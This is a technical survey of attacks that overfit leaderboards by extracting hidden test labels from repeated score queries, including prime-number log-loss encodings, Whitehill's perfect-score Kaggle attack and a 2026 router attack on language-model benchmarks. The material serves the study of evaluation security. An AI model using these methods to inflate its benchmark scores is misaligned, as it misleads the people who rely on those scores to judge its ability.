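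The votes are more likely to change which label is chosen when the model is less confident. Suppose each of 50,000 images has two candidate labels. The votes of 5,200 random lists typically shift the log-odds between the candidates (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) by about 0.6. If the model gives the candidates probabilities of 90% and 10%, the log-odds start at 2.2 and the votes seldom change the outcome. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the log-odds start at 0.2 and the votes often decide the outcome. If the attacker varies only 10,000 of the images, the typical shift grows to about 1.4, because the same number of scores is used to infer a fifth as many labels.

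In 2019, Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50v2, a standard image classifier, which was right on 75.1 percent of the 50,000 test images. The correct class was among its top two for 85.3 percent of the images and among its top ten for 95.3 percent. They then simulated the attack ten times in each of several versions:

| What the attacker varied | Average gain after 5,200 queries |
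|---|---|
| All images and all 1,000 classes | 0.42 points |
| The 10,000 images the model was least sure of, all classes | 1.44 points |
| The same 10,000 images, the model's top two classes only | 3.0 points |

A gain of three percentage points means 1,500 more correct images, which raises the model's score from 75.1 to 78.1 percent without making it any better at recognizing pictures. The restrictions also prevent the attacker from correcting the model's errors on the 40,000 images left alone and on any image whose correct class isn't in the model's top two.

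Feldman and colleagues saw the result as a partial explanation of why ImageNet had lasted so well. Researchers had reported hundreds of results on its test set and had probably made thousands more queries while tuning their models. The best attack gained three percentage points of accuracy with a similar number of queries, and it was sophisticated enough that researchers were unlikely to carry it out by accident.

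Joint decoding could improve on the three points that voting gained in the test. By the coin-weighing formulas, 5,200 exact scores should be more than enough to determine which of the two candidate labels, if either, is right for each of the 10,000 images.

### A later test on language models

Allouah and Duchi adapted the majority attack to language-model benchmarks in 2026. Two existing models take the place of the two labels. A coin toss decides which model answers each question, and the resulting mixture, a "router", counts as one submission. A router's score depends on the coin tosses only on questions where the two models' scores differ. The attacker submits many random routers, keeps those that did well, and builds a final router that sends each question to the model that most of the kept routers used for it.

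The experiment consisted of 250 trials on each of four benchmarks, using archived scores for individual questions. Each trial split the questions into a set scored by the leaderboard and a set held out for checking. The attacker chose two models with complementary errors and made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly refreshed questions, and 32,768 on each of the other three.

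The leaderboards gave less feedback than Kaggle's. One version published an average score only when it set a new record. Another published a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. On the first version, the final router beat all the genuine models on the scored questions in an average of 48.5 percent of trials, ranging from 0.8 percent on one benchmark to 76 percent on another. On the second, the average was 95.2 percent. The final router never came first on the held-out questions on either version.

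These results show that the attack still works on current types of benchmark, and that an attacker can use it to take first place by mixing two models that other people built. They cannot be compared directly with the three points on ImageNet, because the budgets, the feedback and the measure of success differ.

### How the number of queries grows with the number of classes

The 2019 theory left open how the number of queries needed for a given small gain grows with c. For the weighted vote it grows roughly as c², while the upper bound rules out only growth slower than c. *Open Problem* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) asks how many accuracy measurements it takes to overfit a multiclass test by a given amount.

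Acharya and Suresh answered that growth in proportion to c is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. They gave two fast attacks, one for small numbers of queries and one for large numbers, each with all its queries fixed in advance.

For small k, the attacker divides the examples into k − 1 blocks of similar size. The opening query predicts class 2 everywhere, and each later query switches one more block to class 1. If the score rises when a block switches, the block contains more examples of class 1 than of class 2. The final list gives each block whichever of the two labels is more common in it. Acharya and Suresh proved that for n ≥ c and 2 ≤ k ≤ 1 + n/(2c), the expected accuracy is at least

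1/c + (1/8)·√(k/(cn)).

The same guarantee holds for a single query, with a slightly different rule. It also holds for any hidden key, because the attacker can make every key look random by shuffling the class names separately for each example.

The attack exploits chance imbalances. In a block of s examples drawn from c classes, the counts of class 1 and class 2 typically differ by an amount on the order of √(s/c), and the attacker gains about half that difference per block. With two classes, this is no better than weighted voting. For 4,000 labels and 400 queries, each block holds about ten examples, and the more common label covers 62 percent of a block on average. The attack improves on random lists when c is large.

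For large k, the attacker concentrates on b = 1 + k/(9·ln c) examples, gives each of them every class equally often over the k queries, and predicts class 1 for all the others. For each of the b examples, the attacker then chooses the class whose queries had the highest average score. This is voting again, but with far fewer labels varying at once. The correct label now leads by about √(k/b) standard deviations instead of √(k/n). By the choice of b, that is about 3·√(ln c), or nearly eight standard deviations for 1,000 classes, enough to beat 999 rivals. For k > 9·c·ln(c), the expected accuracy is at least

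1/c + k/(36·n·ln c).

Together, the two attacks match Feldman and colleagues' upper bound up to logarithmic factors. That bound also covers adaptive strategies, so choosing queries based on earlier scores can improve the gain by at most a logarithmic factor in the ranges the theorems cover.

The guarantees for the block and concentrated attacks sometimes leave a gap between the numbers of queries they cover. For 10,000 examples in ten classes, they overlap, because the block attack's guarantee holds up to 501 queries and the concentrated attack's begins at 208. On a test set the size of ImageNet, the block attack's guarantee ends at 26 queries, when accuracy has risen from 0.10 to about 0.14 percent. The concentrated attack's guarantee begins above 62,000 queries, which is more than the number of images. The ImageNet test used 5,200 queries, so neither theorem applies to it.

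With a single query, the best achievable accuracy is known almost exactly. In a simple attack, the attacker predicts class 1 for every example, then submits the same list as the final answer if the score is at least 1/c and switches every label to class 2 otherwise. Acharya and Suresh proved that no strategy can guarantee an expected accuracy above 1/c + (1/2)·√(1/(n(c − 1))) on every key. For 4,000 binary labels, that limit is 50.8 percent, and the simple attack reaches 50.6 percent on random labels. With more than one query in the small-k range, the best proven attack and the upper bound still differ by a factor of about √(ln n).

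## Reading labels out of log-loss and other summed losses

Every correct prediction adds the same amount to accuracy, but with log-loss the attacker decides how much each example can add. If the attacker chooses these amounts so that no two labelings have the same total, one score identifies every label.

This assumes exact arithmetic, meaning that submissions and scores can have as many digits as the attacker needs, which real interfaces don't allow.

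### Giving every labeling its own total

Suppose there are two classes and the attacker submits probability uᵢ for class 1. Changing the label of example i from 0 to 1 changes its term from −ln(1 − uᵢ) to −ln uᵢ, which lowers the sum of the terms by

wᵢ = ln(uᵢ/(1 − uᵢ)),

the logarithm of the submitted odds. Call this the example's weight. If C is the sum when every label is 0, then

n · loss = C − (total weight of the positive examples).

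The attacker chose the probabilities, so they know C and all the weights and can compute the total weight of the positives from the score. To recover the labels, they need to choose weights for which that total identifies the positive examples.

In their 2020 paper, Aggarwal and colleagues use odds of 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, squaring each time. The weights are then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in units of ln 2. For three examples, the submitted probabilities are 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17, and C is ln(3 · 5 · 17) = ln 255. This gives

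3 · loss = ln 255 − m · ln 2, where m = y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃.

Each of the eight possible keys has its own loss:

| Labels of examples 1, 2, 3 | m | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.847 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.616 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.385 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.154 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 4 | 0.923 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 0.692 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 6 | 0.461 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 0.230 |

The attacker can decode a reply without the table. A loss of 0.692 gives m = 5, and since 5 = 1 + 4, examples 1 and 3 are positive. With five examples, m = 18 = 2 + 16 would mean examples 2 and 5 are positive.

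### Distinct subset sums

Powers of two work because they have distinct subset sums, meaning no two groups of them have the same total. Any numbers with this property can serve as weights. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} has it, but {1, 2, 3} doesn't, because 1 + 2 = 3. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the score would be the same whether only example 3 was positive or only examples 1 and 2 were.

Whole-number weights have to grow quickly if every subset is to have a different sum. A set of n positive whole numbers has 2ⁿ subsets, and their sums all lie between 0 and n times the largest number, so the largest number must be at least (2ⁿ − 1)/n. Paul Erdős asked how small it can be, and Gu (2025), in *A Generalisation on Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, improves some known bounds for a version with vectors instead of numbers.

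In log-loss, the odds grow far faster than the weights, because each weight is the logarithm of the odds. If the weights are powers of two, the odds for the tenth example are about 10¹⁵⁴ to 1, so the submitted probability begins with more than 150 nines.

The attacker could avoid such extreme values by choosing probabilities at random. Whitehill points out that random real numbers give every labeling a different loss with probability 1. But random weights have no pattern that helps with decoding, and the simplest way to find the labeling that matches a score is to try every labeling. Prime numbers give moderate probabilities and fast decoding.

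### Prime numbers as odds

In their 2021 paper on log-loss, Aggarwal and colleagues have the attacker give each example a different prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) as its odds. Adding the weights of the positive examples amounts to multiplying their odds, so the score reveals the product of their primes. A whole number has only one prime factorization, so the factors identify the positives.

Write qᵢ for the i-th prime. The attacker submits uᵢ = qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ) and computes T, the product of all the numbers 1 + qᵢ. When the score comes back,

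product of the positive examples' primes = T · e^(−n · loss).

The paper works through a case with five examples and hidden labels 0, 1, 1, 0, 1:

| Example | Prime | Submitted probability of class 1 | Hidden label | Probability given to the hidden label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5/6 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 11 | 11/12 | 1 | 11/12 |

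The probabilities in the last column multiply to 55/2304, so the interface returns a loss of ln(2304/55)/5, or about 0.747. The attacker sees only this number. Here T = 3 · 4 · 6 · 8 · 12 = 6,912, and multiplying T by e^(−5 · loss) gives 165. The attacker then checks which of the five primes divide 165. Since 165 = 3 · 5 · 11, examples 2, 3 and 5 are positive and the other two are negative.

Decoding takes one division per example. The 4,000th prime is 37,813, so even for 4,000 labels no submitted probability has to exceed 0.99998. The difficulty is now the precision of the score, because the product of the first 4,000 primes has about 16,000 digits and the attacker must calculate it exactly to be sure of every label.

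The numbers don't have to be prime, as long as each is greater than 1 and no two share a factor. The 2020 paper used twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 5 and 7 or 11 and 13, and submitted 5/7 and 11/13. That version relied on the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes to guarantee enough pairs for a test of any size, but the 2021 construction needs no conjecture.

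### More than two classes

With c classes, each example can add one of c amounts to the loss. In the attack by Aggarwal and colleagues, the attacker assigns a prime qᵢ to each example i and makes that example's class probabilities proportional to 1, qᵢ, qᵢ², …, qᵢ^(c−1). If the hidden label is class j, qᵢ appears j − 1 times as a factor in the recovered product.

With three examples and three classes, the submission is:

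| Example | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 1/13 | 3/13 | 9/13 |
| 3 | 1/31 | 5/31 | 25/31 |

The denominators multiply to 2,821. If the loss is ln(2821/90)/3, or about 1.148, the attacker recovers 90 = 2 · 3² · 5. The prime 2 appears once, 3 twice and 5 once, so the labels are classes 2, 3 and 2.

High powers make the probabilities extreme when there are many classes. A worked example in the other 2021 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, on noisy losses, avoids high powers by using a different prime for every class of every example. Its first example has probabilities 2/10, 3/10 and 5/10, and its second has 7/31, 11/31 and 13/31. If the recovered product is 26 = 2 · 13, the first example is in class 1 and the second is in class 3. A test set the size of ImageNet would need 50 million primes, the largest being 982,451,653. If the attacker assigned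 the primes in order, the smallest submitted probability would be about one in two million.

### Which losses can reveal every label

In the paper on noisy losses, Aggarwal and colleagues call the codomain of a loss function (the set its values come from) separable if at least one submission gives every possible labeling a different score. They also define a stricter version where the scores must differ by enough to be told apart despite noise.

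Accuracy isn't codomain separable when a test has two or more examples, because all the keys that differ from the attacker's submitted list in exactly one place give the same score. The same is true of squared error if the interface accepts only 0 or 1 as a prediction, since it then counts mistakes. A host can therefore prevent single-query recovery by requiring hard labels, although count queries still work.

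If the interface accepts probabilities, the analysis of log-loss extends to any binary loss that averages one term per example. An example's weight is the amount by which its term falls when its label changes from 0 to 1. The loss is codomain separable if the attacker can choose predictions whose weights have distinct subset sums. Positive weights alone are not enough, even without noise, although one theorem in the paper states that they are. If two examples have the same weight and different labels, swapping the labels leaves the score unchanged. The paper's constructions for particular losses do use weights with distinct subset sums.

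The table gives the weight for several losses and a submission, adapted from those constructions, that separates all the labelings:

| Loss | Weight of an example | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss | ln(u/(1 − u)) | uᵢ = qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ) |
| Squared error | 2u − 1 | uᵢ = ½ + ln(qᵢ)/(2n) |
| Itakura–Saito | 1/(1 − u) − 1/u − ln(u/(1 − u)) | 2/3, 4/5, 16/17, … |
| Norm-like, with exponent α ≥ 2 | α · (u^(α−1) − (1 − u)^(α−1)) | the uᵢ that makes the weight ln(qᵢ)/n |
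| Log-loss on raw scores z | z | 1, 2, 4, 8, … |

For squared error, each weight is the logarithm of a prime, divided by n. The attacker computes the product of the positive examples' primes as e^(n · (Σuᵢ² − n · score)) and factors it as before.

The submission used in the powers-of-two attack on log-loss also reveals the labels under Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from a measure used in speech processing. The first three weights are about 0.81, 2.36 and 13.16, and each weight is greater than the sum of all the earlier ones, so the attacker can decode the labels from the largest weight down. If the total is at least 13.16, example 3 is positive, and the attacker subtracts its weight before testing example 2.

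The last row covers interfaces that take a model's raw outputs and convert them to probabilities. With two classes, the usual conversion is the sigmoid function, u = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The weight is then z itself, so the attacker can submit the powers of two directly. With more classes, the usual conversion is softmax, which exponentiates the raw scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The attacker can obtain any set of positive probabilities by submitting their logarithms.

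The first four losses in the table belong to or derive from a larger family, the Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex curve φ. The loss for label y and prediction u is the height of the curve at y above the tangent line drawn at u:

φ(y) − φ(u) − φ′(u) · (y − u).

Taking φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and φ(x) = x · ln x + (1 − x) · ln(1 − x) gives log-loss. If φ is finite at 0 and 1, subtracting the loss for label 1 from the loss for label 0 gives a weight of

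φ(0) − φ(1) + φ′(u).

For a smooth, strictly convex curve, the slope φ′(u) rises continuously with u, so the attacker can choose weights from a continuous range. Any such range contains n numbers with distinct subset sums, so replacing log-loss with another smooth loss from this family does not prevent the attack.

### Squared error and real-valued targets

Squared error is also a common score for predicting quantities such as prices or temperatures. The hidden targets can then be any real numbers, but the attacker can still recover them exactly, one at a time.

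The attacker first predicts 0 for every example and gets the score S₀, the average of the squared targets. The next submission changes the prediction for example i from 0 to some number a. The squared error for that example changes from yᵢ² to (a − yᵢ)², and no other term changes. If the new score is S,

n · (S − S₀) = a² − 2a · yᵢ, so yᵢ = (a² − n · (S − S₀))/(2a).

Suppose a test has four examples, the all-zero submission scores 15.1225, and changing the first prediction to 10 raises the score to 24.1225. The difference multiplied by 4 is 36, so the first target is (100 − 36)/20 = 3.2.

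*Attack RMSE Leaderboard* (Xie, 2018) gives a more general version. Once the attacker knows S₀, the score of any submission a₁, …, aₙ reveals the sum a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ. If the interface reports RMSE, the square root of the average squared error, the attacker squares it first.

Recovering n arbitrary targets this way takes n + 1 queries. The submission and the hidden targets can be seen as two points in n-dimensional space, and the score measures the distance between them. Distances from n + 1 suitably placed points are enough to locate an unknown point. With fewer than n distances, infinitely many positions usually remain.

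An attacker can improve a score with far fewer queries. Submitting 1 for a block of examples and 0 elsewhere reveals the sum of the targets in that block, which gives their mean. If a model's predictions for a block of s examples are too low by δ on average, adding δ to each reduces the total squared error by s · δ². When the targets have known limits, Xie uses an optimization program to keep the corrected predictions within those limits.

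The attacker can also combine earlier submissions, as in the weighted vote on accuracy. Suppose the columns of a matrix A are r linearly independent submissions. The weighted sum of them with the lowest squared error on the hidden targets has coefficients

x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy.

The attacker can compute AᵀA from the submissions and get Aᵀy from the scores, and so can do the calculation without knowing any individual target. On the scored examples, the combination does at least as well as the best submission in it, and the attacker can work out the combination's score before submitting it.

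If the targets are whole numbers from 0 to c − 1, two queries recover them all. Xie first submits all zeros, then 1, c, c² and so on. The sum that the score reveals then has the targets as its base-c digits. Suppose the targets are three people's ages, all under 100, and the attacker submits 1, 100 and 10,000. A sum of 610,734 splits into 61, 07 and 34, so the ages are 34, 7 and 61. This works only if the interface accepts predictions far outside the range of plausible ages.

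### Decoding an inexact product

Factoring works only if the recovered product is a whole number. If the score is slightly off, the attacker might get 170.2 instead of 165 and would have to find the nearest number that some labeling could have produced. Such a number is square-free (no prime factor repeats), and all its prime factors are among the first n primes.

Aggarwal and colleagues search outward from the computed value instead of trying all 2ⁿ labelings. In the five-example test, the search starts from 170.2 and rejects 170 because it is divisible by 17, which isn't one of the five primes. It later rejects 175 because it has 5 as a factor twice, and stops at 165.

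They give a running time for this search that is less than exponential in n. But with 20 primes, only about a million numbers between 1 and 5.6 × 10²⁶ qualify, so a search from an arbitrary starting point could take a very long time. They avoid this problem by scaling the weights so that the largest permitted error moves the product by less than one half. The attacker can then round to the nearest whole number, which is always the right one, and divide it by each prime.

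### What the hardness result does not prevent

Aggarwal and colleagues also studied the problem of deciding, for an arbitrary scoring function, whether any submission separates all the labelings. They concluded that this is co-NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. That check has no known fast method.

Their proof turns a formula into an artificial scoring function, treating the hidden labels as values of the formula's variables. Every labeling that makes the formula false scores 0, and every other labeling gets its own positive score, constructed using primes. Two labelings therefore share a score only if both make the formula false, so the scoring function is separable exactly when at most one labeling makes the formula false.

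The published proof has a gap. It uses formulas in which several three-variable clauses must all hold, and the question is easy for these formulas because any clause that can fail does so for at least an eighth of all variable settings. The same approach works for formulas that need only one of several clauses to hold, and the question is hard for those.

This hardness does not protect a test's labels, because it applies to a procedure that must handle every possible scoring function, and an attacker only has to handle one known function. For log-loss, squared error and the other losses in the table, the attacker already has a formula for a submission that works. An attacker can also recover some of the labels without separating every possible labeling.

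### Probing a few labels at a time

The attacker can also recover the labels in batches. In each query, the attacker probes b examples and gives all the others a neutral prediction, one that adds the same amount to the score whatever the label is. For log-loss with c classes, the neutral prediction is a probability of 1/c for every class, which always adds ln c before the division by n. The sum for the probed examples is then

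n · loss − (n − b) · ln c.

Suppose the attacker probes the first three of 4,000 binary labels with the probabilities 2/3, 4/5 and 16/17 and submits ½ for the rest. Subtracting 3,997 · ln 2 from 4,000 times the loss leaves ln 255 − m · ln 2, just as in the test with only three examples. By moving the same three probabilities to the next three examples each time, the attacker recovers all the labels in 1,334 queries. The attacker can write all these submissions in advance, so withholding the scores until the last submission arrives would not stop the attack.

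Whitehill used batches in his demonstration on Kaggle. Once he had recovered a label, he replaced its neutral prediction with a near-certain correct one. These correct predictions add almost nothing to the loss, so his leaderboard score usually improved as the attack went on. If r labels are already known, the amount to subtract becomes (n − b − r) · ln c.

Other losses have neutral predictions too. For squared error on binary labels it is ½, which adds ¼ whichever label is correct. For any smooth Bregman loss that is finite at both labels, it is the point u between 0 and 1 where the slope φ′(u) of the loss's generating function φ equals φ(1) − φ(0). The mean value theorem guarantees that such a point exists. Squared error on real-valued targets has no neutral prediction, so the attacker instead compares two submissions that differ only on the probed examples.

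Larger batches need fewer queries but can need much more computation. If the attacker decodes by trying every labeling of a batch, each query requires cᵇ trials. For 4,000 binary labels:

| Labels per query | Queries | Labelings to try in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 25,600 |
| 12 | 334 | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 200 | 210 million |
| 40 | 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4,000 | 1 | about 10¹²⁰⁴ |

Recovering five labels per query takes fewer queries than the 852 accuracy queries in Lindström's design, and recovering twelve brings the total just below 335, the minimum for any accuracy attack. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the computation stays manageable for large tests if b grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

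The trade-off depends on how the attacker decodes the score. Whitehill found his probabilities by random search, so he had to try the possible labelings. Even then, an attacker can split a batch of 40 into two halves, list the roughly one million possible totals for each, and look for a pair that adds up to the observed score. With probabilities based on powers of two or primes, the attacker can read the labels directly from the score, so in exact arithmetic a larger batch requires no search.

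## How rounding, clipping and hidden subsets limit each query

An attacker can recover every label from a single log-loss score only if submissions and scores have enough digits. Real interfaces clip submitted probabilities, round the scores they report and often score only part of the test set. Blum and Hardt included limits on score precision among the "poorly understood heuristics" that competition hosts rely on. For log-loss, the effect of clipping and rounding can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Clipping limits how far one label can move the score and rounding hides small changes, so each query can reveal only a few labels.

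### How many labels fit in one score

An attacker who probes b labels with c classes in one query has to tell cᵇ labelings apart, so the interface must be able to return at least cᵇ different scores. Ten labels with three classes need 59,049 scores, and an eleventh label triples that number.

Clipping fixes the range of these scores. If the interface raises every probability below γ to γ, no example can add more than −ln γ to the sum, which is 34.54 for a typical limit of 10⁻¹⁵. The least an example can add is −ln(1 − (c − 1)γ), which is almost zero. The average loss of the probed examples therefore lies in an interval of length

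R = ln(1 − (c − 1)γ) − ln γ.

Whitehill used this to bound the smallest gap between the average losses of two labelings. The cᵇ possible losses have cᵇ − 1 gaps between neighbors, and together these gaps cannot exceed R. The smallest gap is therefore at most

R/(cᵇ − 1).

The interface reports the average over all n examples, so the probed labels can move the score by at most b·R/n. If the interface rounds to multiples of ρ, that range contains fewer than b·R/(nρ) + 2 rounded values. To recover a batch with certainty from one query, the attacker needs

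cᵇ ≤ b·R/(nρ) + 2.

The contest that Whitehill attacked had 512 test examples, three classes and scores with five decimals. With clipping at 10⁻¹⁵, the numbers are:

| Labels probed | Possible labelings | Rounded scores available |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | about 27,000 |
| 6 | 729 | about 40,500 |
| 10 | 59,049 | about 67,500 |
| 11 | 177,147 | about 74,200 |

One query can therefore reveal at most ten labels, and an attacker who probes each batch once needs at least 52 queries for the whole test. If every query instead varied all 512 predictions, the score could take about 3.5 million values, and the counting limit would be 38 queries.

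A place-value design, like the one that recovered whole-number targets from squared error, can recover eight labels per query, so this attack would take 64 queries. The attacker numbers the probed examples from 1 to 8 and makes the class probabilities of example i proportional to 1, e^(−w·m) and e^(−2w·m), where m = 3^(i−1) and w = 0.007. The labels are then the base-3 digits of a whole number, and each unit of that number adds 0.007/512, or about 0.000014, to the score. That is more than one rounding step, so all 6,561 possible labelings give different rounded scores. The smallest submitted probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is large enough that clipping doesn't change it.

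The same formula shows which restrictions cost the attacker most:

| Examples | Classes | Decimals | Clipping limit | Most labels per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3 | 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 |
| 512 | 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 512 | 3 | 4 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 |
| 512 | 3 | 3 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 |
| 512 | 3 | 2 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 |
| 512 | 3 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 13 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |

Clipping does little to limit log-loss queries because the range of the loss depends only on the logarithm of the clipping limit. Raising that limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 percent reduces the number of labels recovered per query by two, while rounding the score to one fewer decimal place reduces it by three. Having ten times as many examples has the same effect as removing a decimal place, because only the product of the number of examples n and the rounding step ρ matters. On the test with 50,000 examples,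 changing one label can produce only about 70 different rounded scores, too few to distinguish 1,000 classes.

Other losses have different ranges. Under squared error, changing a binary label moves its term by at most 1, so no clipping is necessary. With 512 binary labels and scores rounded to five decimals, an attacker can recover at most 11 labels per query, compared with 16 under log-loss. Under Itakura–Saito loss, a term can grow in proportion to 1/γ rather than log(1/γ), so a clipping limit of 10⁻¹⁵ hardly restricts the attacker.

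Even when the limit is zero, an attacker can narrow down a label over several queries. Suppose the loss on the 512-example test is reported to one decimal. The attacker gives one class of one example a probability of 10⁻¹³, splits the rest evenly between the other two classes, and leaves all the other examples neutral. If the unlikely class is correct, the loss is 1.155 and the interface reports 1.2. Otherwise the loss is 1.098 and it reports 1.1. Testing two of the three classes is enough to determine the label.

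### The attack on a live Kaggle contest

In 2017 Whitehill tried the batch attack on the Intel & MobileODT Cervical Cancer Screening competition. Participants had to build a classifier to sort cervical scans into three categories, to guide treatment. For the first stage, Kaggle published 1,821 labeled training images and 512 test images. It allowed five submissions a day and returned the log-loss on all 512 test images without added noise.

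Whitehill first needed probabilities that would give different labelings distinguishable scores, and random values often don't. In one of his examples, with four probed images, two labelings have average losses of 1.18479 and 1.18488. If those images were part of a 512-image test set, the two scores would differ by less than a millionth, which is too little to distinguish them at five decimal places.

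He tried standard optimization software, but in its solutions each example's probabilities didn't add up to 1. He then generated about 10,000 random sets of probabilities, ranging from nearly 1 down to about 10⁻¹⁴, and kept the set with the largest minimum gap. For six labels, the best set had a minimum gap of 0.00152 in average loss, which is 0.000018 in the reported score, or nearly two rounding steps. For seven labels, he never found a minimum gap above 0.0001, about a seventh of what is needed when scores are reported to five decimals.

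The attack then went as follows:

1. Two queries probed one label each, to check that the code worked.
2. Thirty queries probed four labels each.
3. The remaining queries probed six labels each. After each one, Whitehill's program tried all 729 labelings and chose the one whose loss was closest to the reported score.

He filled in the recovered labels as he went, but his score sometimes got worse because a batch could contain a label he had given a tiny probability. The smallest probability in his six-label set was about 4 × 10⁻¹³, and if that class was correct, it added 0.056 to the score.

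After 98 rounds, Whitehill had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000, without training a classifier or downloading the images. The batch sizes add up to 97 probing queries, so the last submission was presumably the completed list. At five submissions a day, 98 rounds take 20 days.

Whitehill's perfect score put him fourth of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. Several other contestants also had perfect scores, and he notes that Kaggle apparently ranked ties by submission time. He couldn't tell whether the others had earned their scores honestly.

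For the second stage, Kaggle released a larger test set that included the original 512 images. The public leaderboard still used only those images, so Whitehill kept his perfect score until the contest ended. The final ranking, which decided the $100,000 in prizes, used the whole set. He had submitted 1/3 for every class on the other images, which made up 75 percent of the total, and he fell to 225th place. His final loss must have been about 0.82, since those images each contributed ln 3 and the original 512 contributed almost nothing.

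The rules also required winners to hand over training code that could reproduce their predictions before they could receive the prize. Whitehill suggested that future research examine whether an attacker could get around this by designing a plausible network that produces the recovered labels.

### A probable misprint in the reported error

To decode a batch, the attacker estimates the average loss of the probed examples from the rounded score. The estimate is slightly off, but decoding is guaranteed to be correct if the error is less than half the smallest gap between the average losses of different labelings. Whitehill reports that the largest error in any round was below 0.0061 and describes this as less than half of 0.00152, but 0.0061 is about four times 0.00152. The later workshop version of the paper repeats the figure.

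Rounding cannot produce an error that large. A score with five decimals is off by at most 0.000005. Converting it to the average loss of a batch multiplies the error by 512 and divides it by the number of labels probed, so the largest possible errors are:

| Labels probed | Largest error from rounding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00256 |
| 4 | 0.00064 |
| 6 | 0.00043 |

Whitehill probably meant 0.00061, which is less than half of 0.00152. It is also just under the maximum error for batches of four, about where the largest of 30 random rounding errors would fall. The figure probably leaves out the two single-label queries, whose errors could have been larger. Either way, rounding could not have caused a wrong label, because batches of six have a maximum error of 0.00043, below their safe limit of 0.00076.

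### Scores in double precision

Some interfaces return the score exactly as the computer stores it, usually in double precision, which uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. In their 2021 paper on log-loss, Aggarwal and colleagues tested the prime-number attack on such scores, using 10,000 random binary labelings for each test-set size. A single query recovered every label in test sets of up to ten examples. The attack became unreliable on larger sets and never succeeded on those with more than 47 examples.

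The product that the attacker must factor soon becomes too large to store reliably. The first ten primes multiply to about 6.5 billion, but the first 14 multiply to 1.3 × 10¹⁶, and double precision cannot store every whole number that large. With more classes, the product grows faster because the attack uses powers of primes. In simulations with two to ten classes, recovery failed at smaller test sizes as the number of classes rose.

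Splitting the labels into batches solved the problem. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the attack on the labels of four real datasets, using one query for every five labels:

| Dataset | Labels | Accuracy with one query | Accuracy with n/5 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB movie reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 48.9% | 100% |
| Banknotes, genuine or forged | 1,372 | 44.5% | 100% |
| Wisconsin tumors, benign or malignant | 569 | 34.5% | 100% |
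| Haberman's patients, survived or died | 306 | 26.5% | 100% |

The 5,000 queries for the movie reviews took 53 milliseconds in total. Aggarwal and colleagues did not try to minimize the number of queries and expected fewer to be enough.

These results depend on the extra digits. With the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, one labeling of a batch gives the product 3 · 7 = 21 and another gives 2 · 11 = 22. On a test of 25,000 examples, the two scores differ by 0.0000019, a difference that rounding to five decimals would usually hide. The attacker would then have to spread the weights across the whole range that clipping allows. Powers of two multiplied by 0.26 would recover eight labels per query, or all 25,000 in 3,125 queries.

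Aggarwal and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of queries that φ-bit arithmetic requires, but it gives far too few. It allows one label for every prime up to 2^((φ−5)/4), or about 3,000 labels per query at 64 bits. A 64-bit score has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so it cannot identify more than 64 binary labels. Recovering n binary labels therefore takes at least n/φ queries, or 63 for 4,000 labels and 64-bit scores. The proof shows that the computer can distinguish the submitted probabilities, but not that it can distinguish the resulting scores. The formula for more than two classes has a different fault, a sign error that makes the number of labels per query grow with the size of the test.

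In their paper on noisy losses, Aggarwal and colleagues tested batches with other scores. In one test, they used Itakura–Saito loss to recover the survival records of the 2,201 people in a Titanic dataset. Each score had an error of up to 0.0001, which is more than rounding to four decimals can cause. They recovered every record in about 220 queries, ten labels at a time. They recovered fewer labels per query when the interface took raw scores and applied softmax, because calculating the exponentials uses some of the available precision.

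### When the attacker doesn't know which examples count

When a contest scores only a hidden part of the test set, an attacker can still recover the scored labels if the interface uses the same examples each time. Whitehill gives a method with three steps:

1. Find one scored example. The attacker submits neutral predictions for every example except one. If the loss differs from ln c, that example counts toward the score.
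2. Estimate the number of scored examples, s. The chosen example moves the loss away from ln c by an amount proportional to 1/s, so the attacker looks for the combination of s and label that best fits the score.
3. Probe the whole test set in small batches, and for each batch find the combination of labels and scored examples that best fits the score.

Precision matters most in the second step. Suppose there are three classes, s = 512, and the attacker gave the example's correct class a probability of one in a million. The loss is then 1.12345 instead of ln 3 (1.09861). If the interface reports five decimals, only s = 512 fits. With three decimals, the reported loss of 1.123 fits any s from 511 to 532. With two decimals, 1.12 fits any s from 482 to 776.

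In the third step, an unscored example has the same effect as a neutral prediction. Each probed example therefore has c + 1 possible states instead of c, so a batch of four examples with three classes has 256 possible combinations instead of 81. The attacker must also avoid giving any class a probability close to 1/c, because a scored example of that class would look unscored.

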